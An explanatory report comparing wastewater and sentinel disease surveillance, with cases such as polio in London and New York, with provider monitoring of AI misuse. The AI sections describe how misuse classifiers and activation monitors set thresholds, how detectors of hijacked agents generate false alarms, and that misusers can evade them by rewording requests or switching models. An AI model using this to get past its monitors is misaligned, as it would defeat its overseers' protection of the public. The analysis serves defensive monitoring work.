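# Wastewater and sentinel disease surveillance as a model for detecting misuse of frontier AI: what transfers and what does not

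## What disease surveillance and AI misuse monitoring each try to detect

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of health data to guide action against disease. Public health agencies almost never test a whole population, so they rely on cases that doctors and laboratories report and on a limited number of clinics that record illness in a standard way. They also test sewage, which the United States has done on a national scale since 2020. Companies that run AI models face a partly similar problem. Hundreds of millions of people use the models, a small share of them intend harm, and no staff could read every conversation. Whether public health methods would help these companies, or the governments that oversee them, depends on what each kind of monitoring has to detect.

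Misuse has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's safety strategy, defines it as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. An example is a hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Shah and colleagues treat a system that causes harm by mistake, or that knowingly works against its developer, as a separate problem. One difference from a virus is therefore that every case of misuse involves a person or group with a purpose.

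### Four kinds of disease surveillance

The most familiar method is testing individual patients, which shows whether each one has the infection. Together, the results also give a picture of the population, but a distorted one, because they include only people who seek a test or whom a doctor decides to test. A rise in positive results can mean more infection or just more testing. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Integrated respiratory virus surveillance guidance for the EU/EEA* (2026) makes this point about systems that count positive tests without a clinical rule for whom to test.

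Compulsory case reporting builds a public record out of individual diagnoses. According to *How We Conduct Case Surveillance*, a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), hospitals, doctors and laboratories must report each case of a listed disease to the local or state health department. The department uses the report to control the outbreak, check that the patient gets effective treatment, and offer tests and preventive care to people whom the patient may have exposed. It can then choose to send the case to CDC without identifying details. Local law sets the list of reportable diseases, and CDC follows about 120 conditions, according to its *What is Case Surveillance?*. *Nationally Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)*, from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, gives a figure of nearly 3 million case reports a year from more than 3,000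 agencies. Officials learn from these reports who has a diagnosis, where, and whom to contact next, but nothing about people who never see a doctor. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) calls systems designed to cover the whole population "comprehensive", but adds that they rarely capture every case.

Sentinel surveillance tracks illness through a selected group of clinics or hospitals instead of trying to find every patient. These sites volunteer to record illness using a shared definition, and staff swab some of the patients and test for several viruses at once. If the sites serve a population of known size that resembles the country as a whole, officials can calculate how common the illness is and how much of it each virus causes. Participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) surveillance meeting in Istanbul acknowledged that systematic testing at a few sentinel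 sites could give information as good as, or better than, testing large numbers of samples in a universal system. The network's weak point is its dependence on clinicians' time and motivation.

Pooled environmental sampling does not rely on patients. In wastewater surveillance, the main example, workers collect sewage at a treatment plant and a laboratory measures the genetic material of a pathogen in it. The result describes everyone in the plant's sewershed, the area that drains into it. The main attraction, according to CDC's *National Wastewater Surveillance System (NWSS)*, is that people with and without symptoms both shed virus into the sample, whether or not they have access to health care or seek it. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) traces the growth of the US network from 295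 sites in 2020 to more than 1,800 in 2024, when it covered about 45% of the population. The median site reports two samples a week, so roughly 4,000 samples a week represent about 178 million people. Officials can use them to tell whether a pathogen is present in a community and whether the amount is rising, but not who has it or how ill they are. ECDC classes wastewater as a supplement to a core of clinic, hospital and laboratory surveillance.

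*Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses "sentinel" differently, for a place where a new pathogen is likely to enter a larger community. Its leading example is an airport with many international arrivals. ECDC wants sentinel clinics to be typical of the country, which suits measuring how common a disease is. The committee favours airports because they are untypical, which suits detecting a disease's first arrival.

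### What an AI provider records and how it finds misuse

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives users access to it. Its usage logs can contain users' prompts, the model's outputs and tool calls (actions such as running a command or searching the web), and account details. How much a provider keeps, and for how long, varies with the company, the product and the customer's contract. These records are sorted by account, unlike sewage, which arrives already mixed, so a provider that wants a picture of the whole population has to pool them itself. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic did this with software that summarises conversations in aggregate.

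The search for misuse usually starts with automated classifiers, programs that score material for signs of harm. Shah and colleagues mention classifiers that output a probability of harm, methods that read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and manual audits of what the model has written. Someone also has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one way to score sessions and set that cut-off. The researchers divide each recorded session into chunks and score every chunk. They subtract a reference threshold from each score, using one threshold for the user's requests and another for the model's assistance, and take the highest result as the session's score. They then run the detector on harmless sessions and adjust the cut-off to keep the share it wrongly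 flags within a target. The designers therefore choose the false positive rate, and the share of real misuse that the detector catches follows from that choice.

Human investigators then read the flagged conversations, look for related accounts and try to judge intent, which can be hard because a professional security tester and a criminal may type the same request. Providers also learn of cases through outside tips, for instance from a victim, a security company or the police. Outsiders can sometimes collect evidence themselves. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a project named GPTracker, whose researchers gathered more than 750,000 customised chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store over eight months and found thousands that broke the platform's rules. They could do this because the store is public, but they cannot see private conversations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues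 (2026) connect many misuse incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For these models, there may be no provider with logs.

### Estimating how common misuse is, and finding a misuser

Both fields estimate prevalence, the share of people or conversations that have some property at a given time. They also try to detect rare actors, which means finding particular cases, where even one may matter a great deal. These two tasks need very different amounts of data.

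Suppose that 1% of the conversations on a service involve attempted fraud, and an analyst draws 10,000 at random and judges each one correctly. About 100 will be fraudulent. The standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the sample size. Here that is √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the analyst can report a prevalence of 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, a sample of 10,000 gives about the same margin whether the service has a million conversations or a billion. For the same reason, health agencies can use a modest network of clinics to estimate how common a disease is across a whole country.

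Suppose one conversation in a million is dangerous, say because the user is seriously trying to build a weapon. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one dangerous one is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is one in a million. For a sample of 10,000, that chance is about 1%. A 95% chance requires about 3 million conversations.

| Share of conversations that are dangerous | Expected number in a sample of 10,000 | Chance of at least one in that sample | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one |
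|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 100% | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | about 3 million |

Even the larger sample would be of little use for stopping individual users. At this rate, 100 of a service's 100 million conversations would be dangerous, and a random sample of 3 million would include about three of them, leaving the other 97 users free to continue. Catching all of them would require examining every conversation.

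An empty sample is also weak evidence of safety. If 10,000 random conversations include no dangerous one, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 in a million (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n). The National Academies committee raises a similar difficulty with rare pathogens, where the initial aim is to find out whether the pathogen is present. A positive sample can trigger repeat sampling and genetic sequencing, but a negative one from a large treatment plant may only mean that the virus is too dilute to detect. How informative a negative result is depends on the test's sensitivity, the number of people infected, the population size, the chance that infected people contribute waste to the sample and how much virus they shed. The committee therefore recommends sampling smaller groups at higher risk.

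A single bottle of sewage can hold traces from many thousands of people, though each person's contribution is diluted. A random sample of 10,000 conversations lacks this advantage because it contains no trace of the conversations left out.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

Providers can avoid the sampling problem because software can score every conversation, but the difficulty is then false alarms. Suppose a service has a million users, 10 of them misusers, and its detector has 99% sensitivity (it flags 99% of misusers) and a 1% false positive rate (it flags 1% of harmless users). It would flag about 10 misusers and 10,000 harmless users. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are misusers, would be about 0.1%, so investigators would review roughly a thousand people for each misuser they found. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change this. For half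 of the flagged users to be misusers, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

The figure of 10 in a million is an illustration, and nobody has a good real estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect at much higher rates of attack, in experiments on a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector ranked a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of sessions, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the researchers calculate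 that only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. Results also depended heavily on what the harmless sessions looked like. At 2% prevalence, 11.7% of alerts were real when the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were hard to tell from attacks. Only one detector in that comparison kept more than half of its alerts correct at 2%. For misuse monitoring, a good average score therefore seems to reveal little unless one also knows how common misuse is and what the harmless traffic looks like.

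Detector errors do less damage to estimates of prevalence. If 10% of users were misusers, the detector in the example above would flag 10.8%, and an analyst who knew its error rates could work back to 10%. The correction doesn't identify which flagged users are innocent. It also becomes unreliable when misuse is very rare. If 10 in a million users were misusers, even a tiny error in the estimated false positive rate would far exceed the rate of misuse.

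Misuse can be easier to detect when it takes many conversations. If a dangerous project takes 100 conversations and a classifier has a 5% chance of flagging each, the chance of at least one flag is more than 99%, assuming the chances are independent. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, since a user who finds wording that gets past the classifier will keep using it. Repeated use also makes false positives more likely. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation, a harmless user with 100 conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one flag, again assuming independence.

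### Five questions for comparing the cases

Several papers have applied epidemiology to AI, mainly to make sense of publicly reported incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up how often AI causes harm, how many people use it and how readily anyone reports the harm. Turning a count into a rate requires a denominator, the total from which the cases come. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes looking for precursors of harm across a population, and *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens the duties of AI companies to the monitoring that drug makers must do after a medicine goes on sale. None of these papers compares wastewater surveillance with the monitoring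 of AI usage logs. That comparison is mostly an inference from separate literatures on public health and AI security, and it may hold for some kinds of misuse but not others. Five questions help to determine where it holds.

1. Who holds the data? US health departments manage about 80% of the country's wastewater sites, as Mark-Carew and colleagues report, and the law obliges doctors to report cases. Usage logs mostly sit with a few companies.

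2. Can anyone trace a signal to a person? In wastewater the answer is usually no. CDC says that its samples cover enough people that results are not associated with an individual, and by default it does not publicly show data from sewersheds serving fewer than 3,000 people. There are exceptions. According to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026), researchers in Cook County, Illinois, tied a measles signal to a single patient. A usage log leads to an account from the start, though the account may carry a false name.

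3. Does the signal grow if the monitors miss it? An infection that spreads will usually be easier to find next week, so a surveillance system can afford to miss the earliest cases. One person planning an attack may never produce a larger signal. A fraud technique that other criminals copy might.

4. Does the target adapt to being watched? Viruses mutate, sometimes in ways that defeat a test, but they do not learn where the sampling sites are. A misuser can reword a request, open more accounts or move to a model that nobody monitors.

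5. What action follows? Much of public health action works on populations: vaccination campaigns, advice to the public, extra hospital beds. It can go ahead without a name. Banning a user or calling the police requires one, and a mistake falls on an innocent person. The National Academies committee advises settling the action before designing the sampling. Testing the toilet waste of individual aircraft makes most sense if officials are prepared to test or quarantine the passengers of a plane with a confirmed positive. If they only want to warn local hospitals, a pooled sample from many planes may suit them better, and it costs less.

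## Testing sewage for poliovirus and the COVID-19 virus

Laboratories have looked for poliovirus in sewage since the 1930s, and the COVID-19 pandemic made this specialist method common. Ibitoye, Semancik and colleagues, in *Wastewater Surveillance for Infectious Diseases*, count more than 3,000 monitoring sites in 58 countries. They place poliovirus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in their highest class of evidence, meaning that many studies have reliably detected the pathogen and found that its level in sewage closely tracks clinical cases.

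### From an infected person to a published number

Infected people shed virus in their faeces and other bodily fluids. They can start shedding it before they have symptoms, according to North Carolina's health department. The virus then mixes with water from showers, factories and rain, so the virus from one person is extremely dilute by the time it reaches the treatment plant.

A worker at the plant can fill a bottle by hand, but this "grab" sample captures a single moment. An automatic sampler can instead collect small amounts over 24 hours, for example one for every 200,000 gallons of flow, and pool them into a composite sample. CDC's *Developing a Wastewater Surveillance Sampling Strategy*, guidance from the pandemic, describes composites as more representative and says one litre should be enough. Where few people are known to be infected, it recommends testing sludge, the solids that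 settle out early in treatment, because the virus is more concentrated there.

CDC's *Wastewater Surveillance Testing Methods* describes the laboratory work. Staff keep the sample at 4°C to slow the breakdown of the virus's genetic material (RNA). They also add a known amount of a similar virus, such as one that infects cattle. If only a tenth of the added virus remains after processing, much of the target virus has probably been lost too. Staff concentrate the sample by filtering it, spinning it or making the virus clump together, and then extract the RNA. An enzyme converts the RNA to DNA, and a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies one chosen stretch of it until there is enough to measure. PCR finds only the sequences the laboratory has chosen, so finding an unexpected virus requires untargeted sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample.

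The test measures the concentration of virus in the sewage, which falls when it rains even if the number of infections stays the same. Laboratories can correct for this by calculating the amount of virus per person per day as C × Q / N, where C is the concentration, Q the daily flow and N the population. For example, if a plant serving 100,000 people receives 40 million litres a day containing 10,000 copies of the viral gene per litre, the result is 4 million copies per person per day. If rain doubles the flow and halves the concentration, the result is still 4 million. Laboratories can also divide by the amount of a marker of human faeces, such as a pepper virus that people excrete after eating peppers. This helps when commuters or tourists change the population. Both methods need extra data, and the National Academies committee notes that waiting for a plant's flow records can delay the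 results.

CDC stopped adjusting its national index for flow and population in August 2025, partly to reduce processing errors. It now compares each site with its own past. Analysts take the logarithm of each concentration, remove outliers, and set a baseline at the 10th percentile of the site's readings over the past two years. They subtract this baseline from the current level and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings usually vary. The state figure is the median of its sites, the regional figure the median of its states, and the national figure the median of the regions. For COVID-19, an index of up to 2 counts as "very low" and anything above 7.8 as "very high". Comparing a site with its own history removes lasting differences between sites but doesn't correct for a single very wet week.

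The index therefore shows whether there is more virus than usual. It can't be converted into a number of infected people because, according to CDC's sampling guidance, too little is known about how much virus each person sheds. It also takes at least three samples to establish a trend, or at least eight days at two samples a week.

### Why sewage reveals infections that clinics miss

Most people infected with poliovirus never know it. *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis* (Link-Gelles, Lutterloh and colleagues, 2022) reports that type 2 virus paralyses about one in 1,900 unvaccinated people it infects. At that rate, the chance that 1,000 such infections cause no paralysis is (1 − 1/1,900)^1,000, or about 59%. A health service that waits for a paralysed patient could easily miss an outbreak of that size, even though all 1,000 people may be shedding virus into the sewers.

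With COVID-19, the larger problem was that people stopped getting tested. In Catalonia, clinical reporting caught about 40% of infections before the Omicron variant and 19% after officials limited testing to people with severe symptoms, according to estimates cited in *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a 2026 review. Reported cases would have roughly halved even if infections had stayed level, but a change in testing policy does not reduce the amount of virus in sewage.

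Sewage testing also covers people who deliberately avoid individual tests. During the 2025 US measles outbreak, some people refused tests and some communities were reluctant to disclose infections. Ibitoye and colleagues report that wastewater became the main source of reliable data on where measles was spreading. However, sewage testing misses homes with septic tanks because they aren't connected to sewers.

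### Poliovirus in London in 2022

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which people excrete for several weeks after a dose. Where many people are unvaccinated, this virus can pass from person to person and regain the ability to paralyse, and is then called vaccine-derived poliovirus. The UK has used an injected vaccine without live virus since 2004. It protects very well against paralysis, but a vaccinated person can still carry poliovirus in the gut and infect others.

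In February 2022, routine tests found a vaccine-like type 2 poliovirus at the Beckton treatment works, which serves almost 4 million people in north and east London. The UK finds a handful of these viruses each year, usually because a traveller has recently had the oral vaccine. They soon disappear, but this one persisted. In *Sustained detection of type 2 poliovirus in London sewage*, Klapsa, Wilton and colleagues report 118 genetically linked isolates from 21 of 52 samples taken between February and July. All had lost two of the mutations that keep the vaccine strain weak, and 20 had changed enough to count as vaccine-derived. The genetic links suggest that a single virus was spreading, since a series of recently vaccinated travellers would have brought in unrelated ones.

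Doctors found no paralytic case in the UK, but the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) declared a national incident, and sampling at more sites traced the spread to several boroughs. UKHSA's *Polio immunisation response in London 2022 to 2023* describes the response. In June, family doctors began calling in children under five who had missed vaccinations. The government's vaccine advisers met on 25 July and recommended an extra dose for all children in London aged 1 to 9. The campaign delivered more than 370,000 doses before it ended in December. The last linked detection was in early November, and after a year without further detections, WHO removed the UK from its list of infected countries in December 2023.

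It is hard to know how much of this was due to the campaign. The virus disappeared during vaccination, but there was no comparable city without a campaign, and the injected vaccine is better at preventing paralysis than at stopping spread. The early warning did let officials act before anyone was paralysed, and they needed to know only which city and age group to target.

Officials also looked for infected individuals. Rowland, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Community surveillance after detection of poliovirus in the environment in London*, tested 1,251 leftover stool samples from 1,051 children who had seen a doctor in the affected area. None contained poliovirus. The tests found related viruses at the usual rate, so the method seems to have worked. One reason for the result is that the second part of the survey started after the virus had disappeared from the sewage. The researchers think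 another is that the survey hardly reached under-vaccinated groups, to which the virus may have been confined. Among the one-year-olds in the survey, 95% had completed their first course of polio vaccine, compared with 85% locally. Even in a random sample of this size, finding no infections would not have ruled out an infection rate of about 0.3%.

A positive sample doesn't always call for action. *Notes from the Field* (Huseynov, Saxentoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that vaccine-derived poliovirus was found in late 2024 in the sewage of 16 cities in five European countries, including the UK, with no reported human infections. UKHSA's *Environmental surveillance for polio* says that officials sampled the affected UK sites every two weeks instead of monthly and found no evidence of spread in the community. Under the agency's rules, one-off or brief detections need no public health response.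 In these cases the test has correctly detected the virus, but the virus may have come from a single visitor, so officials wait to see whether it persists.

### New York, where the patient came first

In June 2022 an unvaccinated young adult from Rockland County, New York, went to the hospital with weakness in both legs. The state laboratory found vaccine-derived poliovirus, and officials then checked stored sewage samples that the state had collected to monitor COVID-19 but had not tested for polio. Link-Gelles and colleagues report finding related virus in samples taken up to 25 days before the patient's first symptoms.

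Ryerson, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2*, report that 89 of 1,076 samples from 48 sewersheds contained type 2 poliovirus. Sequencing linked 82 of the 89 to the patient's virus. Repeated detections suggested that the virus was spreading in several counties. On 9 September the state declared an emergency, which allowed midwives, pharmacists and some ambulance staff to give the vaccine.

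Health officials in New York had less success with vaccination at first. Only 60% of Rockland County's children under two had received three doses by August, and Link-Gelles and colleagues found that the first weeks of extra clinics had not meaningfully raised coverage. Ryerson and colleagues argue that finding patients and vaccinating people matter more than testing sewage, and that officials can use vaccination records alone to identify many places at risk. *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023* reports no poliovirus in the participating jurisdictions outside New York, and calls the value of routine testing without an outbreak "unclear". London is a strong counterexample, though its under-vaccinated communities were a known risk and it had a laboratory that already tested for polio.

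### How early the warning comes

The lead time of wastewater surveillance is the delay before infections appear in official statistics minus the delay before they appear in sewage results. Suppose infected people start shedding virus on day 3 and the sewage result arrives on day 8. If they feel ill on day 5, take a test on day 7 and appear in official statistics on day 13, sewage gives five days' warning. If they test on day 5 and the result is public the next day, the sewage result comes two days too late. The lead should therefore shrink or vanish where testing is fast, and grow where people test late or not at all.

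This affects how to read published lead times. CDC's sampling guidance says that SARS-CoV-2 has appeared in sewage "several days" before reported cases, and that trends in sewage have also led trends in new cases by days. Those leads include the time it takes to get a test and record the result. The lead for a measles detection in Houston in January 2025 also includes this delay, since NCDHHS's *NCWMN Quarterly Newsletter* (2025) puts the detection 10 days before the city confirmed and reported the cases. New York's 25-day lead is more impressive because it is a lead over symptoms, but the laboratory did the tests only after the patient's diagnosis, so in practice New York had no warning.

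In an economic model that Ibitoye and colleagues cite, sewage testing detects a new pandemic five days earlier than symptom monitoring, which reduces deaths in the first year from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people. The benefit depends on officials using those five days, and they may want to see a trend first. Confirming a trend from two samples a week takes more than five days, although clinical data also need time to show one.

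### How small an outbreak sewage can reveal

Wastewater testing has no general detection limit in cases per 100,000 people. The available examples vary enormously and involve different pathogens and sewersheds. The National Academies committee describes a study in Miami that detected dengue virus when there were only 0.42 reported cases per 100,000 people. The true number of infections was probably higher, because many people with dengue are never diagnosed.

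For polio in New York, *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* estimates that 0.13% of unvaccinated people in the affected counties were infected, or about 130 per 100,000. Even so, the share of samples that tested positive across the wider area ranged from zero to 60% depending on the treatment plant. The committee also cites research in which six of eight planes tested positive for SARS-CoV-2 when only one infected passenger had been identified on each. One infected passenger in 300 is more than 300 per 100,000, so detecting the virus on a plane is easier than finding the first few infections in a city.

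### Cost, and the US system in 2026

Sewage testing is cheap because one sample covers so many people. Fletcher (2024), in *Post Pandemic*, quotes the French virologist Vincent Marechal, who said that a month of COVID-19 sewage monitoring cost about €300,000 and covered about 40% of the French population. He estimated that monitoring the population directly would have cost about €1.6 billion over the same period, more than 5,000 times as much. Ibitoye and colleagues cite one study in which sewage testing cost $10.5 million to $18.5 million a year less than swab testing, and another in which its annual cost in Nepal and Malawi was put at 7 to 13 US cents per person covered.

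These comparisons are somewhat unfair to individual tests, because patients also learn from them whether they are infected and whom they might have exposed. Sewage testing is a cheap way to follow a trend, but it can't replace a diagnosis. Ibitoye and colleagues consider the evidence on its overall return on investment thin.

Wastewater testing costs little, but its funding is not secure. CDC's national system still receives data from about 1,500 sites a week, compared with the more than 1,800 sites that Mark-Carew and colleagues counted in 2024, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Ibitoye and colleagues report that the system runs mainly on supplementary money from the COVID-19 period. Switzerland had already cut its testing from 117 plants at its peak to 10 by January 2026, and the Canadian province of Ontario ended its programme in 2024. Faust (2026), in *The President's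 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, describes a renewed White House proposal for very large cuts to the US federal health department, but expects Congress to reject it. Even if Congress does, the wastewater system will need permanent funding to replace the emergency money.

### When the virus may not come from people

Sewers also carry waste from farms and food processing. In 2024, researchers found the H5 gene of avian influenza at three US treatment plants in a state where the H5N1 virus had infected dairy cattle. All three plants received agricultural waste, according to the National Academies committee. A PCR test for the gene gives the same result whether the virus came from a sick farm worker or from discarded milk.

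Health officials need to know the source of the virus because they would test and treat people for human infections but investigate farms if the virus came from dairy waste. Ibitoye and colleagues report that many H5N1 detections came from animal waste, which limited what health officials could do with them, and that no one had clearly defined what farmers or health departments should do after a positive result. More sensitive tests would not have solved this, because officials needed other evidence, such as what flows into each treatment plant and whether local clinics were seeing unusual influenza.

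Human sources can be ambiguous too. Ryerson and colleagues point out that an infected commuter may use a toilet in a different county, so an isolated detection doesn't prove that the virus is spreading where it was found. Sequencing helps with polio because it can distinguish virus shed after a recent vaccine dose from virus that has circulated for months, but it can't show where the infected person lives.

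### Following a virus upstream in Wisconsin

Investigators can sometimes trace a virus in sewage almost to a single person. Prater (2022), in *Wastewater monitoring is the ‘public health dream’ that helped fight COVID*, describes how scientists in Wisconsin found a heavily mutated form of SARS-CoV-2 in sewage from more than 100,000 people. They suspected that it came from someone with a very long infection, probably in the gut. They took samples upstream from the main plant, first at district lines, then at manholes, and finally in the pipes of a single building, which housed an office with 30 employees.

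The search is efficient because each round of sampling rules out a large part of the network. If every junction divided the remaining population in half, 12 rounds would narrow 100,000 people to about 25. The search worked because the lineage was rare enough to recognise at every step and the source kept shedding it. Tracing an ordinary winter strain upstream would lead to infected people almost everywhere.

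The researchers still didn't find the person. Identifying them required the cooperation of the people in the building. More than half of the employees agreed to a nasal swab, but none of the swabs showed the virus. The researchers then sought approval to test stool samples from volunteers.

Anonymity in sewage depends on the size of the catchment and on how distinctive the signal is. By default, CDC doesn't publish data for catchments with fewer than 3,000 people, much as Anthropic's Clio withholds groups of conversations that are too small. CDC's policy limits what outsiders can see, but it doesn't prevent an investigator with access to the manholes from sampling further upstream, where the sewage comes from fewer people.

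### Privacy objections and the replies to them

The most basic objection is that nobody agreed to take part. Peter Grevatt, head of the Water Research Foundation, told Prater that collecting health information from a group without consent is "not quite" the same as holding personal infection data, "but it's close". US researchers generally don't need consent because they take nothing directly from an individual. This reasoning is convincing for a city of a million people but much weaker for an office of 30. Prater cites a 2020 legal article which argues that courts could treat small-scale sampling as a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

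Another concern is that authorities will use the same samples for other purposes. Smith (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for Wastewater Surveillance Conducted by the US Department of Defense*, warns that tests could reveal illegal drugs, reproductive health medication or the ethnic make-up of a community. On a military base, sampling would mostly cover lower-ranking personnel because many senior officers live elsewhere, so commanders might punish drug use in the lower ranks but miss it among senior officers.

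David Larsen, an epidemiologist at Syracuse University, argues in Prater's article that good surveillance can protect freedom, because preventing outbreaks also prevents the restrictions that come with them. But he is nervous about tracing a variant to a specific location. At the Paris symposium Fletcher covered, Natalie Ram of the University of Maryland said that health agencies need a community's support before they start, especially when the sampled area is small. In Ontario, officials consulted a gay men's health organisation when they decided to monitor sewage for mpox, which was mainly affecting men who have sex with men. Such consultation can reduce the risk of stigma, but it doesn't let individual residents opt out.

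Smith recommends keeping data at the community level as far as possible, tightening access as the data become more specific, and destroying leftover samples after the planned tests. But destroying samples prevents later tests that nobody planned. If laboratories had not kept samples collected for another disease, New York could not have established that poliovirus had arrived weeks before its patient fell ill.

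## Sequencing sewage to find unknown viruses

New York's laboratory found poliovirus in stored sewage only after a patient was diagnosed and officials knew what to look for. With a new virus, there may be no diagnosis to guide the search, particularly if infected people feel well for months. Laboratories can instead use untargeted (metagenomic) sequencing and try to work out what in a sample doesn't belong there.

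### A measles test that missed measles

A PCR test relies on short pieces of synthetic DNA that bind to a matching stretch of the virus. If the virus has mutated at that spot, the test can miss it and return a negative result. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*, by Pray, Roguet and colleagues, describes such a failure in Wisconsin in February 2026. A resident had caught measles abroad and stayed at home while infectious. The state's standard sewage test found no measles in eight samples from the local treatment plant, and it also failed on virus taken from the patient. A single changed letter in the virus's genetic code had stopped the test from working. Untargeted sequencing and a different PCR test both found measles in the sewage.

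The test's designers had checked it against 97 measles sequences, and fewer than 2% of the sequences then available for this genotype (B3) had the mutation. Between May 2025 and February 2026 the share was 75%. Many US states used the test during those months, and the developers released a corrected version on 2 March. The original did work for another genotype. It detected a different Wisconsin patient's virus at a plant serving about 30,000 people, slightly before the state learned of the case on the same day. The failure came to light only because doctors had already diagnosed the second patient; otherwise there would have been little reason to doubt the eight negative results.

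*Metagenomics* (2026), published by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that runs a sequencing programme, gives several more examples. Its author, Alessandro Zulli, who previously designed PCR tests for sewage, compares PCR to searching a document for a word and untargeted sequencing to reading the document. One strain of mpox had lost the segment that an existing test targeted. Its outbreak began in September 2023, scientists identified the strain four months later, and the first validated PCR test for it appeared in August 2024. In the summer of 2025, sewage in Palo Alto, California, contained as much influenza A as in a normal winter peak, with no matching rise in patients. PCR tests for five subtypes were negative, and sequencing then identified the virus.

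A failed test can occasionally be informative. In late 2020, UK laboratories noticed that many COVID-19 tests were positive for two viral genes but negative for a third, which led them to the Alpha variant. By the time officials published the pattern, Alpha already caused more than half of infections. Zulli has an interest in promoting sequencing, but he considers PCR faster and cheaper for known viruses and expects laboratories to use both.

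### Reading everything and deciding what is suspicious

For untargeted sequencing, the laboratory concentrates the sample and extracts its genetic material much as it would for PCR, but does not choose one stretch to copy. A machine reads a huge number of short fragments. Each "read" is a string of roughly a hundred letters of genetic code, which software compares with libraries of known genomes. The share of all reads that match a virus is that virus's relative abundance.

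This share is tiny because sewage is full of bacteria. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which fewer than 0.6% of reads came from viruses, even after steps to remove solids and bacterial cells. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants, so a laboratory has to pay for many irrelevant reads to get a few from a human virus. The Center for Health Security (2026) describes broad sequencing as historically slower and more expensive than PCR, though its cost has come down.

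A match with a known virus is fairly easy to interpret, but a new threat is harder to recognise. Bradshaw's *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth biothreats* (2024) sets out the options. He wrote it for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, as SecureBio's detection programme was then called. The paper focuses mainly on "stealth" pathogens, which can infect many people without existing surveillance detecting them, for instance because symptoms take a very long time to appear.

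Bradshaw distinguishes static from dynamic detection. Static methods examine the sequence itself. Software might flag a read because it resembles a dangerous virus family, shows signs of genetic engineering, or has features that predict disease. One sample can be enough, and false alarms should be relatively few. But the software's designers have to assume something about what a threat looks like, and someone engineering a pathogen could try to avoid those features.

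Dynamic methods track how often each sequence appears over time. They flag sequences that are new to a site or that become more common in the way a spreading infection would. A pathogen's designer can't easily avoid this growth, since a pathogen that doesn't spread can't cause a pandemic. These methods need frequent samples and accurate counts, and they can also flag harmless sequences that become more common, such as those of a plant virus when a crop is in season.

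Large catchments suit growth-based detection because they average out random variation. But for a very rare virus, a static method may work better with small catchments, where a few infected people can by chance contribute a noticeable share of the sample.

### How many reads a virus leaves in sewage

How early these methods could detect a virus depends on how many reads the virus contributes. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues tried to estimate this in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. Their revised preprint of March 2025, which preceded publication in *The Lancet Microbe*, uses 481 samples from four earlier studies. Three sequenced RNA from sewage in Southern California, the San Francisco Bay Area and Ohio between 2020 and 2022. The fourth sequenced DNA from sewage in Copenhagen.

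The researchers counted reads from 11 human viruses, including SARS-CoV-2, influenza, norovirus and HIV, and used public health data to estimate how many people had each infection at the time. They then linked the two with a statistical model. In simplified form:

expected viral reads = n × B × i

Here n is the total number of reads and i is the weekly incidence, the share of people newly infected that week. For lasting infections such as HIV, i is the prevalence instead. B is a conversion factor, which the model estimates separately for each virus in each study. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for B. It can also use a study that found no reads of a virus, because finding none when many people were infected means B must be small.

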